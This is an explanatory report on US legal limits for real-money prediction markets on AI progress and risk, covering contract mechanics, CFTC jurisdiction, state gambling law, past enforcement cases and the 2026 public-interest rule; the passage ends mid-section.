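# Legal limits on real-money prediction markets for questions about AI progress and risk

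## How event contracts work and which laws apply to them

In a prediction market, people trade event contracts, which pay out according to whether a stated event happens. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price, between one cent and 99 cents, can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. These markets cover elections, interest rates, the weather and, above all, sport. They also cover questions about artificial intelligence, such as when a company will release its next model, which model will lead a public ranking, and whether a government will pass a law on AI.

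Some of these markets use real money. The largest under US supervision is Kalshi, which received its license in 2020 from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures and related contracts. Its main rival, Polymarket, built its business on cryptocurrency. Manifold and Metaculus do not use real money. People on Manifold trade in "mana", a play currency they cannot cash out, while forecasters on Metaculus state probabilities and are scored on accuracy, without trading. The same question about AI can appear on all four sites, but its legal position depends on whether people can win money on it and on who runs the exchange.

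### A contract on a model release

Suppose an exchange lists the question "Will the laboratory release its next model by March 31?" and "Yes" contracts trade at 35 cents. A buyer pays $35 for 100 contracts. If the laboratory releases the model by the deadline, the buyer receives $100, a gain of $65. Otherwise, the contracts expire worthless and the buyer loses the $35.

On the other side, a trader who doubts the release buys 100 "No" contracts at 65 cents each, for $65, and receives $100 if the date passes without a launch, a gain of $35. Together the two traders have put up the $100 that one of them will collect, so neither depends on the other's willingness to pay. Lawyers call this full collateralization, and *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* (North, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the normal arrangement on US prediction markets. Either trader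 can also sell before the end of March. If the laboratory announces a launch event and "Yes" climbs to 80 cents, the "Yes" buyer can sell for $80, a gain of $45, and leave the risk of a last-minute delay to the new owner.

The written terms must define "release." If a few chosen customers get a preview in March and the public launch comes in April, who gets the $100 depends on that definition. Traders call the decision about what happened the "resolution."

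A short calculation shows why the price can be read as a probability. A trader who thinks the event has probability *p* expects a "Yes" contract to pay *p* dollars on average, so buying it at price *q* yields an expected gain of *p* − *q*. Someone who gives the release a 50% chance therefore expects to make 15 cents on each "Yes" contract at 35 cents, and someone who gives it 20% expects to make 15 cents on each "No" contract at 65 cents, so both will trade. Buying "Yes" raises the price and buying "No" lowers it, until the money on the two sides balances. The CFTC likewise describes contract prices as reflecting "the market participants' aggregate beliefs" in a Federal Register notice (2026).

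That aggregate gives more weight to people with more money in the market. Gerlacher and Cohen (2026), in *Prediction markets*, cite an analysis in which 2% of Polymarket's traders accounted for 90% of its volume. Many of the heaviest traders are market makers, meaning professional firms or individuals who keep offers open to both buy and sell so that others can trade immediately. This is risky because whoever hears first that the laboratory has booked a launch for next week can buy at the old price before the market maker withdraws the offer. To protect themselves, market makers set their buying price below their selling price, and the true consensus, if there is one, lies somewhere between the two.

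Fees make the price an even less precise measure of what traders believe. Gerlacher and Cohen report that on Kalshi's market in US gasoline prices, a trader who accepts a standing offer pays between 7 cents and $1.75 per 100 contracts, with the highest fee at a price of 50 cents. The trader who posted the offer pays between 2 and 44 cents. A fee of 7% × price × (1 − price) per contract matches both ends of the range for accepting an offer. At a price of 35 cents, that fee is about $1.59 per 100 contracts. A buyer of "Yes" then pays $36.59 including the fee, and needs to believe that the chance of a release is above 36.6%. A trader who accepts an offer of "No" at 65 cents needs to believe that it is below 33.4%. A trader whose estimate falls between those figures has no reason to accept either offer, so a price of 35 cents is compatible with any estimate in that range.

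Differences between exchanges can be larger than that. Gerlacher and Cohen cite the statistician Harry Crane's calculation that fees alone made Kamala Harris's apparent chance of winning the 2024 election range from about 46% to 52% across four markets. A reader who sees the model release at 35% on one exchange and 38% on another has probably learned nothing from the difference. Also, a contract that cannot trade below one cent cannot show a probability below 1%, which matters much more for questions about disasters than for questions about product launches.

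### How a contract goes on sale

An exchange that offers swaps or futures to the general public must register with the CFTC as a designated contract market. A second type of venue, the swap execution facility, may serve only what the U.S. Code calls eligible contract participants. An individual qualifies with more than $10 million in discretionary investments, or more than $5 million if they are hedging their own risk. Almost anyone who wants to bet $35 on the release of an AI model therefore needs a designated contract market.

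A registered exchange must follow the "core principles" in the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute that gives the CFTC its powers. It may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". It must enforce the terms of its contracts and monitor trading to prevent manipulation, price distortion and interference with settlement. It also needs rules that protect traders from abusive practices, and CFTC regulations require it to give impartial access to eligible traders across the country. Exchanges must also report trading data. In November 2026, the agency approved an alternate reporting framework for certain fully collateralized event contracts, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

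The manipulation test is the hardest one for AI contracts to meet. Peter Malyshev, a derivatives lawyer, told a webinar held by FIA, the futures industry's trade association, that contracts on national elections or major sports leagues may be harder to manipulate than contracts on obscure or thinly traded events (FIA, *Surging volumes have prediction markets facing a legal reckoning in the US*, 2026). A contract on a model release raises concern by that standard, because a small group of employees knows the planned date and some of them can change it.

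Yet the exchange makes the first judgment on whether a contract passes. It sends the CFTC a written statement that the new contract complies with the Act and the agency's regulations, a procedure called self-certification that Congress introduced in 2000. According to the Federal Register notice, the CFTC must receive the filing at least one business day before the contract goes on sale. An exchange that files on a Monday can therefore open trading on Tuesday without a reply from the agency. North and colleagues mention a wait of ten business days, but under the U.S. Code that period applies to new exchange rules and rule amendments, not to new contracts.

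An exchange that wants certainty can ask the CFTC to approve a contract before listing it. The CFTC then has 90 days to decide, and it must approve the contract unless it finds a violation of the Act or its regulations. For a contract on what an AI laboratory will do by the end of March, waiting that long would use up much of the time when the contract is of interest.

By the CFTC's count, exchanges used the procedure to list an average of about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, 131 in 2021, and about 1,600 in 2025. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) counted 12 new exchanges (designated contract markets) between January 2025 and August 2026, with 14 applications pending. The CFTC can still review a contract after it is listed, but with so many filings, exchanges and their lawyers make most of the practical decisions about which AI questions to offer.

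### The laws that can claim the contract

The release contract looks like a derivative to a commodities lawyer and like a bet to a state gambling regulator, and each can cite a statute to support that view.

**The Commodity Exchange Act.** The CFTC's claim to jurisdiction over prediction markets rests mainly on the word "swap", which Congress gave its present definition in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. One clause of the definition lists 22 products, from interest rate swaps to weather swaps. A more general clause, the one that matters for prediction markets, covers any agreement, contract or transaction that provides for a "purchase, sale, payment, or delivery" (other than a dividend on shares) that depends on whether an event happens or on "the extent of the occurrence". The event must be "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

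A contract on a model release fits the definition easily. The payment of $1 depends on an occurrence, and a launch can affect the laboratory's revenue, its competitors and the customers who build on its products. Because the consequence need only be "potential", nobody has to show that it will follow. A contract on whether an AI system will solve some obscure puzzle is a weaker case, though a lawyer could argue that any sign of progress in AI has commercial consequences. Another clause of the definition covers options based on the value of "quantitative measures", and a contract on a model's benchmark score might qualify under it. Read literally, the event clause also covers an ordinary sports bet, so the CFTC has had to set a limit itself, through an exclusion for licensed sportsbooks and casinos that took effect on October 19, 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks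 Takes Effect*).

An exchange can also list an event contract as a future, and the statute's definition of a swap excludes futures. The underlying event must then be an "excluded commodity", which includes an occurrence that is "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract and has a financial, commercial or economic consequence. An AI laboratory chooses its own launch dates, so if the laboratory, or a manager with a say in the date, takes one side of the release contract, the outcome is no longer beyond the parties' control.

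Congress gave the CFTC a way to refuse some subjects. Under what lawyers call the special rule, the agency "may determine" that event contracts in excluded commodities are "contrary to the public interest" if they involve one of these:

- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- activity that breaks any federal or state law
- other similar activity that the CFTC identifies by rule

The wording requires the CFTC to make two separate findings. It must find that the contract involves an activity on the list and then that the contract is against the public interest, which does not follow automatically from the first finding. Once the CFTC has made both, no registered exchange may list the contract and no clearinghouse may accept it. The agency has 90 days from the start of a review unless the exchange agrees to more. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026)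 summarizes a final rule of December 4, 2026, which sets out how the agency will make the decision. No activity on the list covers a product launch, but a contract on whether terrorists will use an AI system to make a weapon would clearly involve a listed activity.

**Securities law.** A contract tied to a single company's shares, or to certain events at a single company that issues securities, may be a security-based swap, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates. Contracts on the finances of individual AI companies are the most likely to fall in this category.

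**State gambling law.** States have their own gambling statutes, and the wording varies. Usually, a person is gambling if they stake something of value on chance or on a future event outside their control and stand to win a prize. The buyer of the release contract has staked $35 on someone else's decision and hopes to collect $100, so on a plain reading the purchase is gambling, whatever the exchange calls it.

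Whether the plain reading counts depends on preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps and futures on designated contract markets. Exchanges argue that this preempts state gambling law, but many states disagree. In the FIA webinar, Ian McGinley, a former director of enforcement at the CFTC, summed up the dispute by asking, "are they a derivative product, or is it gambling?" The answer also affects practical matters such as the minimum age for customers. Gerlacher and Cohen note that event contracts are open to people aged 18 and over, while most states set the minimum age for sports betting at 21.

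A market whose currency users cannot withdraw usually falls outside these laws. Suppose the same 35-cent question appears on Manifold, at 35 mana for a contract that pays 100. No money changes hands when the event happens, so the contract probably lacks the "payment" that the swap definition requires. The trader acquires no claim on a company's securities or their value. Gambling law does not apply because its third element, a prize, is missing, even if the user paid real money for the mana. Reputation sites such as Metaculus are safer still because forecasters stake nothing. These sites can even offer cash prizes for accuracy, as long as entry is free.

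Using play money usually keeps a site outside gambling law, but courts can read "something of value" broadly. In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that virtual casino chips were a thing of value under Washington State's gambling law because they let players keep playing, even though players could not officially cash them in. A site also loses the protection of play money once it lets users convert their winnings into money or goods.

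### Six kinds of AI question

The release contract raises little difficulty under the special rule, but manipulation is a hard issue for it. For other AI questions, the special rule is the harder issue. These questions fall into six kinds, with different weak points.

| Kind | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Product releases and rankings | Will a laboratory release its next model by March 31? Whose model will lead the Arena leaderboard at the end of the month? | Employees know the answer early, and votes can move a ranking |
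| Company events | Will an AI company sell shares to the public this year? | Securities law may apply |
| Laws and policy | Will Congress require a license to train very large models? | Officials may trade on what they know |
| Capability milestones | Will an AI system prove a named conjecture by 2028? | People may disagree about whether it has happened |
| Economic effects | Will US unemployment pass 6% next year? | Official figures settle the contract but do not identify AI as the cause |
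| Catastrophes | Will an attack that uses AI kill more than 1,000 people? | The special rule may bar the contract |

Exchanges settle many AI contracts using the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of models based on users' blind votes between pairs of answers.

Of the possible subjects for AI contracts, economic effects are the most familiar to the CFTC. According to its Federal Register notice, registered exchanges between 1992 and 2008 listed event contracts on the number of bankruptcies, insured property losses and corporate mergers. A contract on unemployment would be similar, and a business that fears a wave of automation could buy it as insurance. Catastrophes are the least familiar subject. The public would benefit most from good probabilities on these questions, and exchanges have the most reason to expect a review of contracts on them.

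The wording of a question can move it from one kind to another. "Will an AI system match people at most intellectual work by 2030?" is about a capability milestone and is nearly impossible to settle. "Will the company announce by 2030 that its system does so?" is much easier to settle, but it is about a company event. The outcome depends on an announcement the company controls, and securities law may also apply.

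### The size of the markets

Polymarket handled over $27 billion in trades in 2025 and Kalshi $23.8 billion, according to Gerlacher and Cohen. McGinley put the total for all prediction markets that year at about $40 billion, which is less than those two figures combined, so these estimates should be treated with some caution. Trading has grown quickly since then. In March 2026, Kalshi's sports contracts alone had just under $10 billion in volume. Robinhood, a brokerage app that offers event contracts, reported more than 12 billion contracts for 2025 and a preliminary 3.4 billion for January 2026, according to K&L Gates.

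Volume overstates the money at risk. The 100 release contracts count as $100 of volume although the buyer paid only $35, and they count again if the buyer sells them. A bookmaker would record the $35 once. Eilers and Krejcik, a gaming research firm whose work Gerlacher and Cohen cite, tried to measure prediction markets the way bookmakers count bets and estimated $2 billion for the United States in March 2026. That is about a fifth of the volume in Kalshi's sports contracts that month.

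AI is a small part of this trading. Sports contracts reportedly make up more than 85% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. If that share held for 2025, all other subjects combined, including AI, elections, economic data, weather and entertainment, came to less than $3.6 billion. The total for AI was probably far smaller. The market for AI questions is therefore much thinner than the headline totals suggest, and a single trader can move prices more easily.

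Polymarket's total also needs qualifying because the company runs two exchanges. The original operates offshore in cryptocurrency and charged no fees on most of its markets in 2025. It is not a designated contract market, so Polymarket can add a question there without certifying anything to the CFTC. The newer exchange is a CFTC-regulated US app that must follow the same rules as Kalshi on self-certification, surveillance and forbidden subjects. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Polymarket was working with the CFTC to bring the main exchange to the United States instead of building up the separate app. In July, Gerlacher and Cohen thought it unclear how long the company could lawfully run both. While both operate, a probability attributed to Polymarket can come from either exchange, and an AI question that no US exchange would certify may still trade offshore.

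## Markets that US authorities closed, restricted or tolerated, 1992 to 2025

US regulators have sometimes acted against exchanges based abroad. The CFTC twice took action against Intrade, which was based in Dublin. It also fined Polymarket in 2022 for serving the public without registering. Two universities requested and received permission to serve traders across the United States, on terms that a research market on AI would probably also have to meet. The Pentagon funded its own market and cancelled it a day after two senators attacked it.

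### The Iowa Electronic Markets

In 1988, faculty at the University of Iowa opened a market where people bought shares in presidential candidates with small sums of real money. They wanted to know whether a market could predict elections better than opinion polls. Shares paid out according to each candidate's percentage of the popular vote, so the price estimated that percentage, not the probability of winning.

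At first, the organizers ran their US markets only in Iowa, where the state attorney general's office had assured them that they were breaking no state law. For the 1992 election, they wanted traders from the whole country and expected about 20 universities to join. One of the organizers, the economist George Neumann, wrote to the CFTC to ask whether this expansion would bring the market under its rules.

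CFTC staff replied with a no-action letter, in which one division of the agency promises not to recommend enforcement against a named person for a described activity. The promise does not make the activity lawful or bind the commissioners.

CFTC staff relied on Neumann's description of the market. It would have fewer than 1,000 traders, who could each invest at most $500, and most invested $25 or less. The four professors in charge took no pay and did not advertise. Staff gave the academic purpose and the unpaid operators as the main reasons for their decision. They took no view on state law, which the organizers had to check for themselves.

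A second letter, which the CFTC dates to June 18, 1993, let the market grow to 2,000 traders per election and add economic indicators. Steptoe (2023) also mentions submarkets on corporate earnings. The CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* later noted that staff had written the 1993 letter "without asserting jurisdiction". Neumann had described the shares as closer to futures than to stocks, but nobody had to settle the question while the market stayed small.

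When the CFTC asked for comments on event contracts in 2008, a group of petitioners urged it to make Iowa's status more generally available (Knowledge Problem, *Prediction Market Petitioners Urge CFTC to "First, Do No Harm"*). The CFTC (2026) listed only two academic institutions with no-action letters like Iowa's. Iowa's market has outlasted most of its commercial rivals by staying too small to cause concern, and James's *US Prediction Markets* reports that it was still open in January 2026.

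### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2001, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began funding work on prediction markets as a tool for national security. One of its contractors, Net Exchange, designed the Policy Analysis Market with a team that included Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* describes a plan to cover eight countries in the Middle East. Each quarter, traders would forecast every country's military activity, political instability and economic growth, as well as US military and financial involvement there. They would also forecast a few wider figures, such as US economic output, US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism.

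The designers cared most about letting traders bet on combinations of events, such as how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, and how that would affect oil prices. The number of prices grows very quickly as events are added. Eight yes-or-no events have 2⁸ = 256 possible joint outcomes, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, a market in all of them needs 255 independent prices. Most of these prices would rarely attract a buyer and a seller at the same time. In an early trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days.

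Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price on any combination and adjusts it after each trade. In laboratory experiments, six traders using the new mechanisms set 255 prices in five minutes, and the automated market maker gave the most accurate results. It needs a subsidy because it pays out more than it takes in, so the team budgeted $50,000 for the losses and limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. They planned to start on September 1, 2003 with 100 testers, each given $100 to trade with, and to admit the public in January 2004.

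On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks, which Wyden called "grotesque". The Secretary of Defense cancelled the whole research program the next morning, before the project reached its testers. By Hanson's account, nobody in Congress asked the designers whether the accusation was true or whether they could drop the offending parts, and DARPA did not defend the designers. No financial regulator or court had ruled on the market.

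Hanson calls the accusation false, and he is right about the main contracts, which covered total casualties rather than individual attacks. But the senators had some grounds for concern. The project's website showed a sample screen whose examples included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack, and DARPA had described the program to Congress in terms of predicting a bioweapons attack on Israel. Before the controversy, Polk, Hanson and colleagues also described plans in *The Policy Analysis Market* for "special event" contracts on near-term yes-or-no questions, which traders would nominate and the operators would accept or reject. The operators could have refused a contract on a single attack, but the published design did not rule one out.

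The project ended even though its bets were limited to a few tens of dollars, too little for anyone to earn much from an attack. Critics objected to the subject of the bets, so a lower limit would not have satisfied them. Seven years later, Congress put terrorism, assassination and war on the list of activities that let the CFTC refuse a contract.

The cancellation also ended work on less sensitive questions. OODA Loop (2003) quotes Bill Adkins of Neoteric Technologies, the other main contractor, who had a DARPA grant to design markets on hybrid electric vehicles and the spread of SARS. Hanson recalls that Neoteric had run demonstrations on SARS and the terrorism threat level but had not chosen its final topics, so the vehicle market was probably only a plan. It is still the clearest technology question in any of these cases, and it was dropped because of a dispute about terrorism. An operator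 who lists markets on AI catastrophes alongside markets on AI product launches similarly risks losing the product markets in a dispute about the catastrophe markets.

### Intrade

Intrade, owned by the Irish company Trade Exchange Network (TEN), became famous for its prices on the 2008 and 2012 US elections. Each contract paid $10 if the event happened. The CFTC's case concerned other contracts on the site, such as yes-or-no contracts on the price of gold, which the agency treated as options. At the time, it banned most options trading outside registered exchanges.

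In 2005, TEN settled a first case over contracts on oil, gold, currencies and Federal Reserve interest rates. It paid $150,000, and the CFTC found that Americans made up up to 40% of its customers, according to CBS News' *Feds charge Intrade with allowing illegal bets*. TEN could keep its US customers but had to show them a pop-up notice whenever they tried to trade a contract closed to them. That September, it also notified the CFTC that Intrade would operate as an exempt board of trade. Such a venue could offer Americans futures and options without full registration if it dealt only with eligible contract participants, mainly institutions and very wealthy individuals.

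The CFTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2012) alleged that Intrade never asked its US customers about their wealth, yet certified every year that it admitted only eligible participants. It also alleged that the pop-up notices were missing. The contracts covered gold, currencies, a US recession, bank failures and an American attack on North Korea. In March 2012, CFTC staff gave TEN two weeks to correct the violations, and the agency sued that November.

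Intrade closed to US customers on the day of the complaint, WGBH's *All Bets Are Off* (2012) reported. In March 2013 it halted all trading and announced an investigation into possible financial irregularities, so the CFTC's case is only part of the reason the exchange failed.

The court case went on for five more years. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders "Prediction Market" Companies to Pay* (2018), the judge found that Americans could trade 5,503 unlawful contracts between 2007 and 2012. TEN had no blocks on 2,027 of them and had lifted blocks on others. The companies returned almost $250,000 to US customers, and in 2018 the judge also ordered them to pay a $3 million penalty, citing their "brazen defiance" of the 2005 order.

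The 2005 settlement had offered TEN a way to continue while giving up fairly little. TEN could have kept its political contracts, which the CFTC did not challenge, and blocked Americans from contracts on commodities and economic figures. To do this, it had to classify thousands of contracts correctly and keep the blocks switched on. Any operator that relies on excluding Americans takes on the same work, and breaking a promise to do it can harm the operator more than the original offense.

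### PredictIt

PredictIt began when Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, asked to run a market like Iowa's but larger. The CFTC (2014) agreed to a limit of 5,000 traders per contract and $850 per trader in a no-action letter of October 29, 2014. The university had calculated that Iowa's $500 limit of 1992 was worth $844.99 in 2014 prices. It also argued that very small markets are poor research tools because one person can move the price. Staff accepted this argument and allowed limited advertising and political traders from outside the participating universities.

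In 2012, the CFTC refused to let Nadex, a registered exchange, list election contracts. In 2014, its staff explained why a university could offer them without registering. The university would not make a profit, its contracts were much smaller, and it did not claim that they would help anyone hedge a business risk. Commercial exchanges could not list election contracts until Kalshi won its court case over them in 2024.

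The university had proposed two sets of contracts, on federal elections and on Federal Reserve interest rates. Over the next few years, PredictIt also listed contracts on the number of Ebola cases in the United States, the number of times Donald Trump would tweet in a week, and NASA's estimate of the change in global temperature. By July 2023, people had traded 47.5 million shares in its market on the 2024 Republican nomination alone.

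On August 4, 2022, the CFTC (2022) withdrew the 2014 letter and told the university to close its remaining contracts by February 15, 2023. Staff listed nine terms from the letter but did not say which the university had broken. At a private meeting in June, they had given three reasons: the for-profit company Aristotle was running the market instead of the university's faculty, a university subsidiary was receiving money from Aristotle, and many contracts fell outside the permitted subjects.

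The CFTC (2023) published those reasons the following March, with 17 examples of contracts it considered impermissible. It also objected to the fees, which were high at 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. Someone who bought 100 contracts at 35 cents each and won would lose $6.50 of the $65 profit, then $4.68 on withdrawing the remaining $93.50, leaving $88.82. That trader would have needed a 39.4% chance of winning to break even.

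By then, Aristotle and a group of traders and academics had sued the agency in *Clarke v. CFTC*. The university did not join them. The CFTC argued that a court could not review its withdrawal of the letter because the letter stated only what staff would recommend. Its lawyers said PredictIt was "free to continue unabated" with or without the letter.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed by two votes to one. Duncan (2023), writing for the majority in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, reasoned that the university had asked for permission to run an unregistered market before spending money on it, and that CFTC staff had granted it in a letter. CFTC regulations let the recipient "rely" on such a letter, and the recipient could not appeal its withdrawal within the agency. The letter therefore counted as a license under administrative law, and the CFTC had probably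 acted arbitrarily by revoking it without explanation. The court told the trial judge to block the shutdown while the case continued.

The ruling did not establish that PredictIt had kept to the terms of its no-action letter. Courthouse News reported that Judge James Ho, who joined the majority, acknowledged that he knew of no other appeals court that had treated the withdrawal of such a letter as a final, reviewable decision. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* warned that the ruling could also hurt regulated firms. If staff cannot easily withdraw a letter, they have a reason to be more careful about granting one to future applicants.

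In 2025, the CFTC's staff relaxed the terms. They removed the limit on the number of traders and tied the investment limit to the maximum individual donation to a federal candidate, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*. The CFTC also added court decisions, legislation, regulations and executive orders to the list of subjects.

| Letter | Limit per trader | Limit on traders | Main subjects |
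|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 1992 | $500 | Fewer than 1,000 in total | The 1992 presidential race |
| Iowa, 1993 | $500 per contract | 2,000 per election, 1,000 per economic submarket | Elections and economic indicators |
| PredictIt, 2014 | $850 per contract | 5,000 per contract | Federal elections and interest rates |
| PredictIt, 2025 | $3,500 per contract, rising with the donation limit | None | Political events, including new laws and regulations |

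To avoid relying indefinitely on a no-action letter, PredictIt's operators obtained a full exchange license from the CFTC in September 2025 and announced plans to expand beyond politics.

### Polymarket

Polymarket opened in June 2020 and had offered more than 900 markets by the time the CFTC acted. They covered the presidential election, the price of the cryptocurrency Ether and the number of COVID-19 cases. James also mentions a market on the development of a COVID-19 vaccine, which, like many AI questions, concerned technological progress by a deadline.

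Polymarket's customers paid in a digital token pegged to the dollar, and programs on a blockchain carried out the trades. BNN Bloomberg's *Event Betting Platform Polymarket to Pay $1.4 Million U.S. Fine* noted that the platform did not take custody of its customers' money. In its order of January 3, 2022, the CFTC (2022) still found that Polymarket created, defined, hosted and resolved the markets on its site. It classed the contracts as swaps, which only a registered exchange could offer to the public.

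Polymarket settled on the same day. It agreed to wind down the markets that broke the law and to pay $1.4 million, which the CFTC had reduced because the company cooperated. Markets on COVID-19 cases and the election were unlawful for the same reason, and a market on AI would have been too, so the CFTC did not need to decide whether any particular question was against the public interest.

Polymarket blocked US internet addresses and continued to operate abroad. In November 2024, federal agents searched the home of its founder, Shayne Coplan, in an investigation into whether the company was still knowingly accepting American customers. The Justice Department dropped the case in July 2025. Within a week, Polymarket paid $112 million for QCX, which had received its exchange license from the CFTC on July 9. The purchase gave Polymarket a legal route back into the United States.

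National Law Review's *How Courts and Regulators Are Redefining U.S. Prediction Markets* (2026) calls the 2022 order a "touchstone" for unregistered platforms. A research group that writes AI questions and decides the outcomes would have trouble arguing that it only publishes software, even if it never handles the traders' money.

### What a small research market on AI would need

These disputes give a fairly good idea of the terms a university would face if it opened a real-money market on AI, though none of them was about an AI contract. The university would need its own no-action letter, because only the named recipients can rely on Iowa's and PredictIt's. The operators would have to work without pay, and any company they hired could not end up running the market. State gambling law would be a separate problem.

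The application would also have to describe the market's subjects carefully. PredictIt's 2025 terms allow the question "Will Congress require a license to train very large models?" But a benchmark score or a model release is not a political event, and CFTC staff have already objected to questions about NASA's temperature figures on a market approved for elections and interest rates. A university that wanted to ask about AI capabilities would have to say so in its application, and staff would have to agree.

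Low stakes would make that easier. At a price of 35 cents, the $3,500 limit buys 10,000 contracts, so a laboratory employee who knew the launch date could gain at most $6,500 before fees, unless friends traded too. Under Iowa's $500 limit, the gain would be about $930. These sums might still tempt someone, but they are much smaller than the possible gains on an exchange without such limits. The drawback, which Victoria University raised in 2014, is that the same limits reduce the reward for honest research and make prices easier to manipulate.

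Competition from commercial exchanges could be a harder obstacle. In 2014, Victoria University promised not to list any economic contract that would compete with one on a CFTC-regulated exchange. If CFTC staff asked for the same promise about AI, the research market could not list contracts on release dates and model rankings, which commercial exchanges already offer. It would be left with the slower and more obscure questions, which attract the fewest traders and are the hardest to settle.

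## Kalshi's election case and the 2026 federal rule on permitted subjects

Commercial exchanges can offer most AI questions today largely because Kalshi won a lawsuit about elections. In 2023, the CFTC barred Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress, using a definition of gaming that could have covered any event contract, including one on an AI model release. A federal judge rejected that definition in 2024. The CFTC later accepted her reading of the law, and on December 4, 2026, it approved a rule based on it.

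### Regulation 40.11 before the lawsuit

In 2011, a year after Congress wrote the special rule, the CFTC implemented it through Regulation 40.11. Under the regulation, exchanges "shall not list" a contract that "involves, relates to, or references" terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. Read literally, this banned every contract that Congress had only allowed the CFTC to review. The law firm Cahill points out that the regulation neither defined the listed activities nor specifically required the public-interest analysis in the statute.

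According to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal that led to the December rule, the agency always treated the regulation as a power of review. When it barred Nadex's election contracts in 2012, it separately found that they were contrary to the public interest. It also treated "gaming" as another word for "gambling" and compared buying a contract to betting on a contest between candidates.

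In December 2020, an exchange called ErisX certified contracts on National Football League games. Only certain businesses and wealthy traders with a commercial link to the games could trade them. A sportsbook, for example, might have used them to offset heavy betting on one team. ErisX withdrew the contracts in March 2021, a day before the CFTC's deadline, and a commissioner later said that staff had already drafted an order banning them. Neither dispute went to court, so neither produced a ruling on what the special rule meant.

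### The ban on Kalshi's election contracts

In June 2023, Kalshi certified contracts that paid out according to whether a named party controlled the House or the Senate in a given term. The CFTC asked Kalshi to hold off on trading while it reviewed the contracts, and barred them on September 22, 2023.

The CFTC argued that "involve" was a broad word, so a contract could involve a listed activity either because of the event it covered or because trading it amounted to that activity. The agency then equated gaming with gambling, which it defined as staking something of value on a game, a contest or a "contingent event". It concluded that Kalshi's contracts involved gaming because customers would be staking money on an election, and unlawful activity because many states prohibit betting on elections.

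After deciding that the special rule covered the contracts, the CFTC found them contrary to the public interest. It revived a test from before 2000 that asked whether businesses could use a contract to hedge risks or set prices. It thought control of one chamber of Congress affected the economy too indirectly for hedging, especially as the contracts paid all or nothing and settled only every two years. It also feared that the contracts would reward people for spreading misinformation about candidates, which it was poorly equipped to investigate.

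The CFTC's definition would also have covered the 35-cent contract on a model release, because a launch is a contingent event and the buyer stakes money on it. Trading the contract could also have counted as unlawful activity, since New Hampshire, for example, counts risking something of value on a future event outside one's control as gambling. The CFTC could have opened a review of any AI question it disliked, but it would still have had to find the contract contrary to the public interest before banning it.

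### How the court read the special rule

Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., set the ban aside. She held that "involve" refers to the event being traded on. Buying a contract is not an act of terrorism or war, so for those subjects the CFTC had to look at the underlying event. Cobb reasoned that "involve" should have the same meaning for gaming and unlawful activity.

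The CFTC could partly answer this, because its broad reading covered the event as well as the trading. Cobb's objection to its definition of gaming was harder to answer. If gaming meant betting on anything, every event contract would involve gaming, and Congress would have had no reason to list particular subjects. She gave the word its ordinary meaning of playing games, or playing them for stakes. An election is not a game, and control of Congress is not an unlawful activity, so the special rule did not apply.

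The court decided the case without ruling on the public interest. The judgment therefore protects contracts on AI launches and AI laws much better than it protects a contract on a terrorist attack, which involves a listed activity under any interpretation.

The CFTC appealed and asked for a stay, which would have kept the contracts off the market during the appeal. On October 2, 2024, about a month before the presidential election, the federal appeals court in Washington refused, leaving Kalshi free to sell the contracts. The judges considered the legal question debatable but found that the CFTC had not shown that trading was likely to cause irreparable harm before they could decide the appeal. According to the CFTC's June proposal, the court dismissed the appeal in May 2025 at the agency's own request, so the judges never decided whether Cobb was right.

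### From a proposed ban to a case-by-case test

In May 2024, while the lawsuit was in progress, the CFTC proposed a rule that would have declared every contract involving a listed activity contrary to the public interest, without a separate finding for each contract (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*). Under a new chairman, Michael Selig, the agency withdrew the proposal on February 4, 2026, saying it wanted to reconsider the matter in light of its disputes with the states.

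In a Federal Register notice that March, the CFTC asked the public which contracts it should prohibit and how its other rules should apply to prediction markets. It received about 3,500 comments, about 300 of them detailed. On June 10, it proposed a new version of Regulation 40.11, which gaming and financial interests fiercely opposed (Marquez, 2026, *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue*). The final rule, release 9334-26, followed on December 4.

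The new rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so it cannot apply before February 2027. Until then, the stricter 2011 wording formally remains in place, although the CFTC does not read it as an automatic ban.

Sports contracts explain much of the effort behind the rule. Gayed reports that the CFTC, in the final rule, put trading in these contracts at about $6 billion in December 2025, across 1.55 million customer accounts. For AI questions, the rule's definition of "involve" matters more than its provisions on sports.

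### When a contract "involves" a listed activity

The final rule keeps the two steps in the statute, so the CFTC considers the public interest only when a contract involves a listed activity.

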